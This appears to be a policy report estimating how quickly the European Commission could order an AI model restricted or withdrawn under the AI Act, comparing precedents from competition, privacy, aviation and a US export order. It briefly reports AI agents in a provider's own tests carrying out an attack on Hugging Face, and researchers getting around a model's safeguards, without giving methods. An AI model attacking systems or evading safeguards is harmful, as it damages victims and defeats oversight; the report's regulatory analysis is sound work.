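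The third situation is the easiest. The lawyers' reading protects only the test, so the Commission could use what happened in the test as evidence that the product is dangerous. The provider would answer that the version on sale has safeguards that the tested version lacked, and the Commission would have to address this in its reasons.

Whichever reading is right, the uncertainty would help a provider in court, because an unsettled question about whether the Act applies would probably count as the serious argument the provider needs to have the Commission's order suspended. The Commission could reduce this risk by directing the order at a model that is clearly on sale in the EU.

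### Pressure to act, and pressure to hold back

Civil-society groups want the Commission to go further. Before the powers began, researchers and organisations wrote to ask it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months have now passed. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained in July that Europe had stayed silent about the first autonomous intrusion on record.

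In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent a second letter, addressed to the heads of government in the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers declare about their own models, such as how much computation they used. The second demand would probably help more in an emergency, because establishing the facts has been the Commission's slowest work so far.

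Washington is pushing in the opposite direction. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. A withdrawal would be much harsher than a fine, and most of the providers it could affect are American.

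There is no direct evidence that this has slowed the AI Office. The Commission sent its first requests a few weeks after Trump's warning, and most of the publicly named recipients are American. But a political threat would be more likely to affect a decision to issue an order than one to send questions. The Commission could point out that the US government forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June, and that several American states are also investigating the summer's incidents, as Virkkunen noted in Lisbon.

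The American midterm elections in November may have changed the balance a little. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU is renewing its push for global AI rules as a result. Trump is still president, so retaliation remains a threat.

Funding also limits the AI Office. The Commission has proposed 38 additional enforcement staff for it, but Soares reports that these posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If an emergency came this winter, the AI Office would have to respond with roughly the staff it had in August, who would also be working on the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

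## How fast have European regulators moved in comparable cases?

European authorities have stopped digital services and aircraft within two to ten days when they thought people were at risk. The European Commission has ordered two interim measures under its current competition rules, one of which took eight months and the other a year. The closest precedent for an order against an advanced AI model comes from the United States, where the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline one day after receiving a warning about it.

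The table counts calendar days from the trigger to the order, or to the company's own suspension if that came first. All the intervals are observed.

| Case and authority | Trigger | Order or suspension | Days | Was the company heard first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's chip contracts (European Commission) | October 2018: investigation starts | 16 October 2019: order | About 365 | Yes, in writing and at an oral hearing |
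| AI assistants on WhatsApp (European Commission) | 15 October 2025: Meta announces a ban | 9 June 2026: order | 237 | Yes, on two sets of objections |
| ChatGPT (Italian data protection authority) | 20 March 2023: data leak | 30 March 2023: order | 10 | No |
| TikTok Lite rewards (European Commission) | 17 April 2024: first request for information | 24 April 2024: voluntary suspension | 7 | It had two days to comment on a threatened order |
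| DeepSeek (Italian data protection authority) | 28 January 2025: first questions | 30 January 2025: order | 2 | Only through its answers to the questions |
| Boeing 737 MAX (EU aviation safety agency) | 10 March 2019: second crash | 12 March 2019: order | 2 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 (US Commerce Department) | 11 June 2026: Amazon warns the government | 12 June 2026: order, and access ends | 1 | Only in informal calls |

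These seven cases are not a representative sample. The fast ones are well known because an authority acted, and nobody keeps a list of cases where an authority could have acted but didn't. The number of days also depends on which event starts the count. The aviation agency took 134 days to act if the count starts at the first 737 MAX crash instead of the second.

### The two slow cases

In both slow cases the Commission ordered interim measures under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, in a competition investigation.

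Broadcom makes the main chips for television set-top boxes and modems. The Commission suspected that it was shutting out rivals through contracts that tied six manufacturers to its chips. According to *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on Commission decision to impose interim measures* (2019), the Commission started investigating in October 2018, sent several requests for information to Broadcom and other companies, and issued a statement of objections (its provisional case in writing) in June 2019. Broadcom replied at length and had an oral hearing. The Commission imposed interim measures on 16 October 2019, 112 days after the statement of objections, which slides from the College of Europe date to 26 June. Broadcom then had 30 days to comply.

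The WhatsApp case concerned access for AI assistants. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that from 15 January it would bar assistants such as ChatGPT from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users. Only Meta's own assistant would remain. The dates come mostly from the European Commission's *WhatsApp soll zugänglich bleiben für KI-Assistenten anderer Anbieter* (2026):

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
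|---|---|---|
| Commission opens proceedings | 4 December 2025 | 50 |
| Objections sent to Meta | 9 February 2026 | 67 |
| Meta replies | 2 March 2026 | 21 |
| Meta readmits rivals for a fee | 4 March 2026 | 2 |
| Supplementary objections | 15 April 2026 | 42 |
| Order | 9 June 2026 | 55 |

The order gave Meta five working days to restore free access. It lasts until the Commission decides the main case. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) gives June 2029 as the latest end date. In those remarks, Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, dated the objections to 6 March. That must be a mistake, because she described Meta's fee as a response to the objections, and Meta had announced the fee on 4 March.

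Meta's partial concession probably delayed the Commission more than a flat refusal would have. After the Commission objected to a ban, Meta replaced it with a fee. The Commission then had to explain why the fee had the same effect and let Meta comment again, and 97 days passed between the fee and the order. In May, Meta offered a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

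An AI provider could do the same in good faith. Suppose the Commission announces a plan to withdraw a model, and on the eighth day the provider installs a new filter. The Commission would have to test the filter and might have to hear the provider again on the result. In an emergency, it would do better to restrict the model before testing the filter.

### TikTok Lite: a threat that worked in two days

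In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app let adults earn points for watching videos or inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). The Commission feared that the programme was addictive, especially for children who got around the age limit.

The Commission acted against TikTok Lite's rewards programme under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for that assessment within 24 hours, but TikTok did not supply it. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme across the EU. TikTok had until 24 April to argue against this, according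 to SCL's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok regarding Tiktok Lite*. Foo's *EU threatens to suspend TikTok Lite's reward programme* reported that a suspension could have followed on 25 April.

TikTok suspended the programme itself on the Wednesday, so the Commission never issued the order. In August the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently binding, 105 days after opening the proceedings.

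The TikTok Lite case is the most encouraging precedent for the AI Office, because the European Commission got the rewards programme suspended in a week, whereas it needed 237 days in the WhatsApp case. It also shows the value of relying on evidence that is quick to check. Proving that the rewards were addictive would have taken months, but the Commission only had to establish whether TikTok had a risk assessment. The Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* gives the missing assessment as the reason for opening the case.

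The AI Office could copy this by demanding the provider's own assessment of the danger on the first day of an emergency, with a 24-hour deadline. If the provider had nothing to send, the Commission would have strong evidence of a breach. The method would be less useful against the leading American companies, most of which already send the AI Office such assessments under the code of practice. The dispute would then be about whether the assessment was good enough, which takes longer to settle.

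TikTok also gave up only a rewards scheme that had run for a few weeks in two countries, and it kept its main app. A provider told to withdraw its best model from the whole EU would have much more reason to contest the order.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The Italian data protection authority (the Garante) has twice acted against a chatbot within days. Its power to do so comes from Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. Such an order restricts data processing rather than the model or chatbot itself, but a chatbot cannot operate if it is barred from processing what its users type.

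On 20 March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details to other users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not informed users properly, had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. The authority's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for a board meeting. The four-member board then had to ratify it.

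OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day, even though it disagreed. The Garante held a hearing with the company afterwards, in early April, and on 11 April it published its conditions, including a clearer privacy notice and a way to object to the use of data for training. OpenAI met enough of them to restore ChatGPT on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

The DeepSeek case was faster but achieved less. The Chinese company's chatbot became popular worldwide in late January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek which data it collected, where it stored them and whether it had used them for training, and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied almost at once that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered an immediate stop on 30 January.

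DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores by then, but people could reportedly still use the website and the copies on their phones. The Garante could do little more than issue its order, because DeepSeek had no office in the EU and denied being subject to EU law. In May 2025 the data protection commissioner of Berlin asked DeepSeek to remove its app from the German stores voluntarily. When it did not, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content. A withdrawal order under the AI Act would be just as hard to enforce against a similar provider.

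### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. On the evening of Tuesday 12 March the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all flights of the two MAX versions by European airlines. A separate order covered foreign airlines flying to, from or within the EU.

EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without knowing why the aircraft had crashed. Another MAX had crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and EASA could not rule out a common cause. The agency normally publishes a draft of such an order for comment, but it can skip this step in an emergency, and it did not need a vote by the member states. The US regulator, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it a day later.

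EASA let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, more than 22 months after the suspension, once Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software. The agency had suspended flights on very little evidence, but it required much more to lift the suspension.

After the first crash, however, the aircraft kept flying for more than four months. One accident could have had many causes, and the regulators relied on new instructions for pilots. An AI emergency might well resemble the weeks after that crash, with a single serious incident as evidence and a provider that has an explanation and a partial remedy.

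### Claude Fable 5: who ended access, and how fast

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off that Friday, after a US Commerce Department order to bar foreign nationals. It was one of two models the company withdrew after the order. A public authority was therefore behind the suspension, although a company initiated it.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call he had scheduled for another reason. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five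 other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Friday's events, in US Eastern Time, were as follows:

- **Morning.** Officials spoke with Anthropic for hours and tried to persuade it to pull the model, an official told Axios.
- **1 p.m.** The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the flaw and removing the models.
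- **5:21 p.m.** The formal order arrived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered both Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.
- **9:59 p.m.** Access through the API ended. The programmer Simon Willison had written a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute, and Willison (2026) published the log with the first failure.

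The company therefore took about four and a half hours from the formal order to switch off a model that, by its own account, hundreds of millions of people could use. This is the best observed figure for how quickly a provider can comply when it runs the model itself, and it is probably close to the fastest possible. An EU order would be easier to carry out selectively, because a customer's location is easier to check than their nationality. A provider in a hurry might still switch the model off worldwide and work out the details later.

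The order was so fast partly because the US government had to do very little first. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to.

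The legal basis was weak, though. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies for years that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order. Article 93 would give the Commission a stronger legal basis.

The evidence was also thin. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the flaw. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing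 them, once the company's new filter was ready.

The Commission could not send a letter without specific reasons, so it would probably take longer than the US government did. If it already has the evidence, the difference would be an estimated day or two.

### Other laws that can stop an AI service

In an emergency, the EU or a member state could also use laws other than the AI Act against an AI service. Several of them are faster or have stronger penalties, but each protects something narrower than safety in general.

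| Law | Who acts | What they can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 | National data protection authority | Processing of personal data, which usually stops a chatbot in that country | The problem must concern personal data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 70 | European Commission | A feature or practice of a very large online platform or search engine | Does not cover a model sold through an API |
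| Digital Services Act, Article 51 | A national court, at the regulator's request | Access to an online service, normally for four weeks at a time | Last resort, and only for crimes that threaten life or safety |
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 8 | European Commission | Conduct that harms competition | Does not protect safety |
| Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 | National consumer authority | Access to a website or app | Last resort, against serious harm from a breach of consumer law |

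**Data protection law** is the most practical of these and has the best record for speed, but it has become harder for a single country to use against the large American companies. In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it directly. It has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users, which puts the Irish authority in the lead. Italy's Garante can still use the GDPR's urgency procedure (Article 66), but its order would apply only there and for no more than three months.

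The Irish authority has also moved quickly. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice. The case was about training data, and the chatbot stayed online.

The Digital Markets Act also allows interim measures, but only for a probable breach of one of the duties it lists. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission did not use the Act against Meta because none of those duties covered AI assistants on WhatsApp. The duties would be even less applicable to a dangerous model.

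Some member states could use emergency powers. During riots in New Caledonia in May 2024, the French government blocked TikTok throughout the territory for two weeks. France's highest administrative court later ruled the block unlawful because the government had set no end date and had not first checked whether milder measures would work, but it accepted that a government may briefly interrupt such a service in exceptional circumstances. This kind of blocking is a crude tool against a model that businesses reach through many different products, but the case shows that a national government could act within a day if alarmed enough.

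None of these laws would let an authority stop a model just because it is good at writing attack software, since that danger doesn't involve personal data, competition or consumer contracts. The Commission would have to rely on the AI Act. But if a chatbot were leaking its users' medical questions, a data protection authority could probably stop it before the AI Office had finished its consultations.

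### Why some cases took days and others months

**Hearing the company first** explains much of the difference in speed. In both competition cases the Commission took about four months to go from its objections to its order, 112 days for Broadcom and 120 for Meta. Vestager said that respect for the rights of defence was "absolute", and the company can see the file, reply in writing and request an oral hearing before the Commission issues its order. EASA and the Garante heard the companies only after acting.

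In an emergency under the AI Act, the Commission could postpone the hearing, as regulators did in the fast cases. In a less urgent case, it could not repeat the two-day deadline for comments that it gave TikTok, because the AI Act sets a minimum period for comments before such an order and the Digital Services Act does not.

**The burden of proof** matters almost as much. Steptoe describes the burden for interim measures in competition law as fairly high, which is why the Commission rarely uses them. Against Meta, the Commission had to define a market and show that WhatsApp probably dominated it, that Meta had probably abused that position, and that the harm would be irreparable. EASA only had to conclude that it could not rule out a common cause for the two crashes. The test in Article 93 is closer to EASA's, since its wording requires neither a market analysis nor a breach. But the Commission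 must still show that the measure is necessary, and a provider would contest this much more strongly than airlines contested the grounding of an aircraft that had crashed twice.

**A visible danger** is the feature of these cases that an AI emergency is least certain to share. Everyone could see the wreckage in Ethiopia, and OpenAI had admitted the leak of payment details. A model's ability to help make a pathogen is invisible until somebody uses it, and experts can disagree about a demonstration, as they did over Fable 5. The summer's attacks by AI agents had real victims, but the Commission was still asking in November how many incidents there had been. The Commission could probably act as quickly as EASA did if attackers shut down a hospital and the model's logs showed how, but it would be slower if the evidence were a research report that the provider disputed.

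The Italian and American cases each had **one decision-maker**, which would be only partly true of an AI Act emergency. The Garante's president could sign alone, and the US Commerce Secretary needed no other department. In the EU, the Commission as a whole would issue the order, although the Commissioners can authorise one of them to adopt a decision on their behalf. The AI Office would draft it, and the Commission's lawyers would surely check it. This procedure has more steps than the Italian or American one, but the Commission's announcement against TikTok came five days after its first question, which suggests that its internal procedures can be quick when the responsible Commissioner wants them to be.

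In every case where the service actually stopped within days, the company shortened the process by giving way. TikTok acted before any order existed, and OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed orders that they publicly disputed. Only DeepSeek rejected the authority's jurisdiction, and its service apparently remained available to Italian users.

Most providers of the leading models have customers, staff and bank accounts in the EU, so they would probably obey as well, but they would risk less by disobeying. The US letter threatened Anthropic with criminal as well as civil penalties. Meta faces a fine of up to 10% of its turnover and daily payments if it ignores the WhatsApp order, whereas the AI Act allows a fine of at most 3% and no daily payments against the provider of a model. The Commission could partly make up for this by asking for a smaller change. TikTok decided in only two days because the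 Commission had threatened one feature, and a provider would also find it much easier to switch off a single dangerous capability over a weekend than to take its whole model off the European market.

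## How many days or weeks would an emergency order take?

If the Commission skipped the prior hearing, it would probably need 4 to 17 days from learning of a danger to order a provider to restrict or withdraw its model. With the minimum hearing but no evaluation, an order would take about 4 to 9 weeks. The full sequence of information request, evaluation, dialogue, hearing and order would take 5 to 9 months. These are estimates, because the Commission has never issued such an order, but parts of them come from legal minimums and observed precedents. Days are calendar days unless the text says otherwise.

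### When the clock starts and stops

The count starts on the day the Commission learns of a concrete danger from a particular model, for example through an incident report or a newspaper. The danger may be older, because providers have several days to report an incident and may notice it late.

The time can be counted until the order takes legal effect, which happens when the Commission notifies the provider, or until people in the EU lose access to the model, which is when the danger ends. If the provider runs the model itself, access can end within hours of notification, as it did with Claude Fable 5. Ending access to copies on customers' own computers would take longer, perhaps one to two weeks, and people who have downloaded the weights may never lose access.

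If the rule that periods start on the next working day also covers orders under Article 93, a provider that received a 24-hour deadline on Friday evening could keep the model online until Monday night. To avoid this delay, the order should require the provider to act at once or by a specific date and hour.

### How the Commission adopts an order

The AI Office can draft an order, but the 27 Commissioners make the decision and are collectively responsible for it. They must follow the rules of procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024).

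Before the formal stages begin, the Commissioner in charge, currently Henna Virkkunen, must agree to the draft. The AI Office then sends it to every department with a legitimate interest. The Legal Service, which checks that the order complies with EU law, must always give its opinion on a decision like this. If the draft is politically sensitive, the Office must also consult the Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's work for its President. The trade department would surely want to comment on an order against an American company.

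The departments normally have at least ten working days to reply, and silence counts as agreement. In urgent cases the Secretariat-General can approve a fast-track consultation, which takes 48 hours unless the Secretariat-General sets a shorter deadline. If the departments discuss the draft at a meeting, weekends and public holidays do not count towards the 48 hours.

The Commission has already gone faster than this. It gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on a legislative proposal about companies' sustainability duties, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026). The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, thought this left the departments too little opportunity to contribute. She suggested allowing less than 48 hours only in exceptional urgency and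 with recorded reasons, and the Commission agreed to justify shortened consultations in future. An attack on hospitals would be a much better reason for a short consultation than a political wish to publish a proposal quickly.

After the consultation, the rules offer four ways to adopt a decision:

| Way to adopt | Normal time | Fastest time | Usable for an emergency order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting of the Commissioners | Weekly, with a request nine working days ahead | Whenever the President calls an extraordinary meeting | Yes, with at least 14 of 27 votes |
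| Written procedure, in which a draft passes when a deadline expires | At least five working days | Three working days, or fewer in an urgent procedure | Yes, but any Commissioner can suspend it |
| Decision by one Commissioner | No fixed time | Same day | Only if the Commissioners have already settled the substance |
| Decision by a senior official | No fixed time | Same day | No, routine matters only |

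Under the urgent written procedure, the President can authorise a deadline of a day or even a few hours, but a single Commissioner can suspend the procedure with a reasoned request. It then resumes only if that Commissioner withdraws the request, though the President can instead move the draft to a meeting. A Commissioner could easily object to an order against a leading American model, given the threats from Washington.

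An extraordinary meeting is the safer route, since one Commissioner cannot block a majority there. In exceptional circumstances, the President can let Commissioners who cannot attend in person join by video. The President should probably have such a meeting ready even while a written procedure is running.

The Commissioners can authorise one Commissioner to act alone, but a general authorisation covers only management and administrative acts "of a routine and recurring nature". Closing the EU market to a widely used model is neither routine nor recurring, so Virkkunen could not simply sign the order, as the president of the Italian data protection authority did with ChatGPT. Requests for information are more likely to qualify as routine, so the earlier stages of a case need not wait for all 27 Commissioners.

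The Commissioners can give one Commissioner a temporary power to adopt a one-off measure whose substance they have already decided. While the AI Office was testing a model, they could agree at a weekly meeting that Virkkunen would restrict it if the tests confirmed the danger. A provider might object that the Commissioners had not decided the substance before they knew the results. The Commission could answer that objection better if they had approved an almost complete text.

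Translation should add about a day. The Commission needs all the official languages only if it publishes the order in the EU's Official Journal or formally sends it to other institutions. To notify one company, it needs the order in that company's language, which is normally English for an American provider and French for Mistral. It also needs versions for the Commissioners in whatever languages the President requires, though the President can assess exceptional cases in which a version is missing.

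The Commission would be unwise to save time by finishing the text after the vote. In BASF (1994), the Court of Justice annulled a decision against a plastics cartel because the Commission had not authenticated it as its own rules required. The Secretary-General's signature now authenticates a decision and takes minutes, but it has to cover the text that the Commissioners adopted.

The ordinary procedure takes at least 15 working days, or three weeks, counting only the consultation and the written procedure. The accelerated procedure would take an estimated two to seven days. Departments may not use the fast routes to make up for administrative delay, so the AI Office could not fairly ask for them if it had left a file untouched for a month.

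### An urgent order without a prior hearing

This timeline assumes that the Commission postpones the hearing because of urgency and that the provider's own documents are enough to establish the danger.

| Step | Low (days) | High (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | 1 | 7 | Estimate; the low figure matches the 24-hour deadline that TikTok received |
| Drafting the order and its reasons | 1 | 3 | Estimate |
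| Consulting departments | 1 | 2 | Low: precedent. High: normal minimum for a fast-track consultation |
| Adoption by the Commissioners | 1 | 2 | Estimate, within the limits of the urgent written procedure |
| Weekend in between | 0 | 2 | Calendar |
| Signature and notification | 0 | 1 | Estimate |
| **Until the Commission notifies the order** | **4** | **17** | |
| Provider cuts off EU users | 0 | 2 | Low: precedent (Fable 5). High: estimate |
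| **Until EU users lose access** | **4** | **19** | |

No step in this table has a fixed legal minimum, because the Secretariat-General can allow less than 48 hours and the President can call a meeting at any time. The Commission could in theory issue an order on the day it learned of the danger, but it has to persuade its lawyers, several departments and a majority of the Commissioners, so four days is the practical minimum. That is slower than the European aviation agency or the US Commerce Department.

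The low total also assumes nothing goes wrong, which is unlikely the first time. The best guess is eight to ten days. The TikTok Lite case supports this estimate, because the Commission needed five days just to announce it intended to suspend a rewards scheme, under a law it had already been enforcing for months.

In the slow version, establishing the facts takes seven of the 17 days, and the Commission's internal stages, including the weekend, take another seven. Getting documents faster could therefore save as much time as a faster vote. But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission's first actions "are always" requests for information, ECO reports. If the AI Office sent an ordinary request in an emergency and waited 18 days for the reply, as it apparently did with OpenAI and Anthropic in November, the slow version would take 28 days instead of 17.

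Drafting can also take longer if officials must first find out which versions of a model are available in the EU so that the order names the right products. In September the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available there, according to a report by the news site heise that Cornelißen cites. It may have known and preferred not to answer.

A short informal hearing could take place while the departments were considering the draft, and it would add no time unless the provider's comments made a second consultation necessary.

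### An order after the minimum hearing

In this case, the danger is serious, but the Commission can wait two weeks before acting, so it has to give the provider ten working days to comment. It still does not evaluate the model.

| Step | Low (days) | High (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting and reading the provider's documents | 3 | 18 | Low: estimate. High: precedent (OpenAI and Anthropic), from a weak source |
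| Drafting the notice, with the Legal Service | 2 | 5 | Estimate |
| Hearing | 14 | 14 | Legal minimum |
| Considering the comments | 3 | 7 | Estimate |
| Consulting departments | 2 | 14 | Minimum under the Commission's rules (fast-track or ordinary) |
| Adoption by written procedure | 3 | 7 | Minimum under the Commission's rules (expedited or ordinary) |
| Signature and notification | 0 | 1 | Estimate |
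| **Until the Commission notifies the order** | **27** | **66** | |
| Provider cuts off EU users | 1 | 7 | Low: estimate. High: precedent (five working days for Meta) |
| **Until EU users lose access** | **28** | **73** | |

The provider's right to a hearing accounts for 14 of the 27 days in the fast version, or about half. In the slow version, the hearing takes 14 of 66 days, while the consultation, the written procedure and the notification together take 22. The Commission itself would be responsible for most of the delay in the slow version.

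The simplest way to save time is to consult the departments while the provider is preparing its comments, since both periods normally last ten working days. The departments would then need to review only what changed because of the comments, and a 48-hour consultation should be enough for that. This would cut the high total from 66 to 54 days. The Commission would have to make clear, in both the file and its letters, that it had not decided the case before hearing the provider.

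The fast version uses both the 48-hour consultation and the three-day written procedure, which require a justification. A provider would have a weak case if it argued that a matter that leaves time for a full hearing is not urgent enough for those shortcuts. The Commission can skip a prior hearing only when holding one is not possible, and its internal rules set a much lower threshold for using the shortcuts.

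### The full sequence

The third timeline follows the escalation that commentators describe as the normal course of a case, with every optional step included.

| Step | Low (days) | High (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request and reply | 14 | 28 | Estimate; the one observed reply took 18 days |
| Assessing the answers | 7 | 21 | Estimate |
| Evaluation | 77 | 105 | Estimate |
| Structured dialogue | 14 | 42 | Estimate |
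| Drafting the notice, with the Legal Service | 2 | 5 | Estimate |
| Hearing | 14 | 28 | Low: legal minimum. High: estimate, with a two-week extension |
| Considering the comments | 7 | 14 | Estimate |
| Consulting departments | 14 | 14 | Minimum under the Commission's rules |
| Adoption by the Commissioners | 7 | 13 | Minimum under the Commission's rules (written procedure or weekly meeting) |
| Signature and notification | 0 | 1 | Estimate |
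| **Until the Commission notifies the order** | **156** | **271** | |
| Provider cuts off EU users | 7 | 30 | Precedents (Meta and Broadcom) |
| **Until EU users lose access** | **163** | **301** | |

The evaluation takes up half of the low total and almost two fifths of the high one. No other step takes nearly as long, so the only way to save a lot of time would be to evaluate the leading models before an emergency.

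The Commission could also reduce the range to 128 to 215 days by holding the dialogue during the evaluation and consulting the departments during the hearing. The dialogue would be less useful, though, because the two sides would be discussing mitigation before they had the test results.

The total fits the Commission's record in competition law, where the order against Meta took 237 days and the one against Broadcom about a year. But it may still be too low. On 4 December, 102 days after the first requests for information, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table allows at most 49 days for requesting information and assessing the replies. If the remaining stages took as long as the table's high estimates, the order would come after 324 days, or nearly 11 months.

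### How the totals change with the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same. All the ranges are estimates of the time until the Commission notifies the order.

| Assumption | Urgent order | Order after the minimum hearing | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 to 17 days | 27 to 66 days | 156 to 271 days |
| Evidence already on file | 3 to 10 | 24 to 48 | 135 to 222 |
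| Christmas closure | 4 to 20 | 36 to 77 | 165 to 282 |
| Provider cooperates | 4 to 12 | 16 to 44 | 138 to 225 |
| Provider contests the case | 4 to 20 | 41 to 94 | 170 to 299 |
| Provider disputes the danger itself | 19 to 45 | 42 to 94 | 156 to 271 |

The **evidence already on file** row leaves out the time for requesting and assessing documents. This scenario is realistic for a provider that signed the code of practice, but less so for Meta and most Chinese companies. For the full sequence, the row also assumes that the evaluation concerns a systemic risk, so no earlier information request is needed.

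The Christmas closure removes seven weekdays, which adds nine to eleven days to a procedure counted in working days. It delays the urgent order much less, because the European Commission's rules require Commissioners to keep a duty rota at certain times of year so that decision-making continues, and staff must support standby arrangements all year round. The table allows up to three extra days for the urgent order because the engineers and lawyers who know the case, both at the provider and in Brussels, may be on holiday.

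The figures assume a cooperative provider that sends its documents within two days in an emergency and within a week otherwise, and finishes its comments in three days. This cooperation saves the most time in a case with a prior hearing. If the provider paused the model voluntarily, EU users would lose access within hours and these timelines would hardly matter.

**A provider that contests the case** has few ways to delay an emergency order, so the table adds only three days for more careful drafting. The main dispute would begin afterwards, in court.

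With a prior hearing, the table adds a two-week extension and, at the high end, a second round of comments in case the Commission introduces a new ground. In the full sequence, the high figure already includes the extension, so the table adds the second round and two weeks for replacing an expert the provider objected to. These figures do not cover a provider that keeps changing its terms or its product, as Meta did in the WhatsApp case.

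An urgent order would be hardest to justify if the provider denied that its model could do what researchers claim. The Commission would then need a narrow evaluation of 15 to 28 days before it could defend a withdrawal. Even the shortest urgent order would take almost three weeks, so the Commission would struggle to argue that it had no time for a two-week hearing. The full sequence would take no longer, because it already includes a complete evaluation.

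The Commission could avoid much of this delay by first restricting the model to vetted customers. A restriction needs less proof than a withdrawal, so the tests could come afterwards, but the restriction would still take four to 17 days.

An emergency at Christmas might be over in a week if the provider cooperated. An urgent order could take nearly seven weeks if the provider disputed both the danger and the procedure.

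### How this compares with the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about three days. The fastest urgent order would have taken longer, even if the Commission had known about the attack from the first hour.

Before 20 July, the Commission would not have known which provider to address. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

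If the Commission had already had its enforcement powers, and OpenAI had reported the incident on the day it reached that conclusion, an order on the urgent timeline would have come between 24 July and 6 August, 11 to 24 days after the attack ended. If OpenAI had taken all five days that the code of practice allows to report, the order would have come between 29 July and 11 August.

| Event | Date | Days after the attack ended |
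|---|---|---|
| Attack ends | 13 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 3 |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | 7 |
| Urgent order, if OpenAI reports at once | 24 July to 6 August | 11 to 24 |
| Urgent order, if OpenAI reports on the fifth day | 29 July to 11 August | 16 to 29 |
| Order after the minimum hearing, if OpenAI reports at once | 16 August to 24 September | 34 to 73 |

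The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, because an order to stop selling a model would not have applied to agents in OpenAI's own tests. But if criminals used a model already on sale for a three-day attack, even a very fast order would come after the damage and could only prevent later attacks.

An emergency order would be more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks, such as a published method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot, or a series of break-ins at different companies. In those cases, an order after eight or ten days would still prevent most of the harm if the Commission learned of the danger early.
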